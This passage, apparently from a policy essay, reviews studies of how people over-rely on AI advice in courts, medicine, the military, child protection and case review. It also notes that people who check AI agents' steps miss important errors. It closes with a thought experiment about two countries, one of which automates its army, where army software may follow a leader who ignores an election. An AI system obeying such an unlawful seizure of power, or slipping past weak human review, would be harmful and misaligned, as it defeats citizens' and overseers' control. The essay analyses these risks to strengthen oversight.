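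Judges seem more independent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised trial in a real court, the court followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but they did not make its decisions more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the same trial, found that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have produced worse decisions. The review found no sign that judges rely too much on such scores. But most of the evidence comes from American courts using fairly simple statistical tools, and a judge may find it harder to reject a well-written draft ruling than a number.

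Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but experts still do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they dropped a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake 29 times. Radiologists did far worse in an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. If a run of correct suggestions makes people less careful, more accurate software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

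Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared how well cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. AI advice led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9%. These shares also count trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how persuasive wrong advice was. The cadets had learned about AI, but they were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52%. Knowing the job may matter more than knowing about AI, and officials who always work with AI may gradually lose their knowledge of the job.

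These results conflict less than they seem to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the worst results came from people with little stake in the answer. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so they are a limited guide to real offices.

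### What useful review requires

The best field evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or simply choose those with the highest scores. The score summarised the family's history, which seems to have freed the teams to discuss what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case together. An official who checks a draft alone, by contrast,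 often sees only the information the software used.

Reviewers also need a reason to make the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they were given a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. A benefits official rarely gets such feedback, because a claimant she wrongly refuses may never come back.

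In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who checked the steps taken by AI agents missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

Human control can also be weak without any AI. In Los Angeles, court staff review up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors who want to win by default, usually because the debtor has not responded. Staff spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases that the court had granted. About 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% should have led to a smaller judgment.

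The researchers then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case. Those who had an AI assistant that quoted the passages behind each recommendation were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than the others. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they might have avoided without it. Giving all 30,000 cases ten minutes instead of four would take 3,000 more hours a year, the work of about two full-time lawyers. A rich city can afford to hire them, but a law that only requires a human decision would not force it to.

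### Two countries that automate opposite halves

Imagine two democracies with equally good AI. Arden automates its army and industry but keeps human judges and civil servants. Borland does the reverse.

| What citizens want to do | In Arden | In Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the state treats people | Officials can apply a new law, and judges can hear complaints | Parliament can order new software, but few people can check what it does |
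| Put pressure on the government by striking | Civil servants can strike, but few industrial workers remain | Industrial workers can strike |
| Remove a leader who ignores an election | Judges and officials can refuse to cooperate, but the army's software may not | Soldiers can refuse, but courts and offices may keep following the leader's instructions |
| Keep the arrangement for decades | Possible if voters pay for it | Difficult, because foreign rivals take customers and threaten its security |

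Citizens could probably change course more easily in Arden than in Borland. Most changes are routine, such as a new benefit rule or a lawsuit against a ministry, and Arden has people who can carry them out and explain what went wrong. Borland could change its software overnight, but a government that wanted to abuse the software could change it just as quickly. Borland would also come under foreign pressure to automate its army and industry, and might end up with people in charge of neither these nor the sheltered domains.

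Borland is safer than Arden in a coup, as long as it still has human soldiers. Arden could reduce its vulnerability without giving up automated defence abroad. It could ban automated units from police work and require several people, including some appointed by parliament, to approve any use of them at home. Germany's constitution already restricts what the army may do inside the country. Domestic limits would not slow Arden's defence against a foreign missile, so international competition gives it little reason to reject them. Arden would also need technical locks to enforce the limits, because a leader who ignores an election result may ignore the law too.

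Arden's citizens would have less control over the economy. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, they could threaten to build their next data centres abroad whenever parliament considered a law they disliked. Human tax officials could still calculate what the companies owed, but couldn't make the companies stay.
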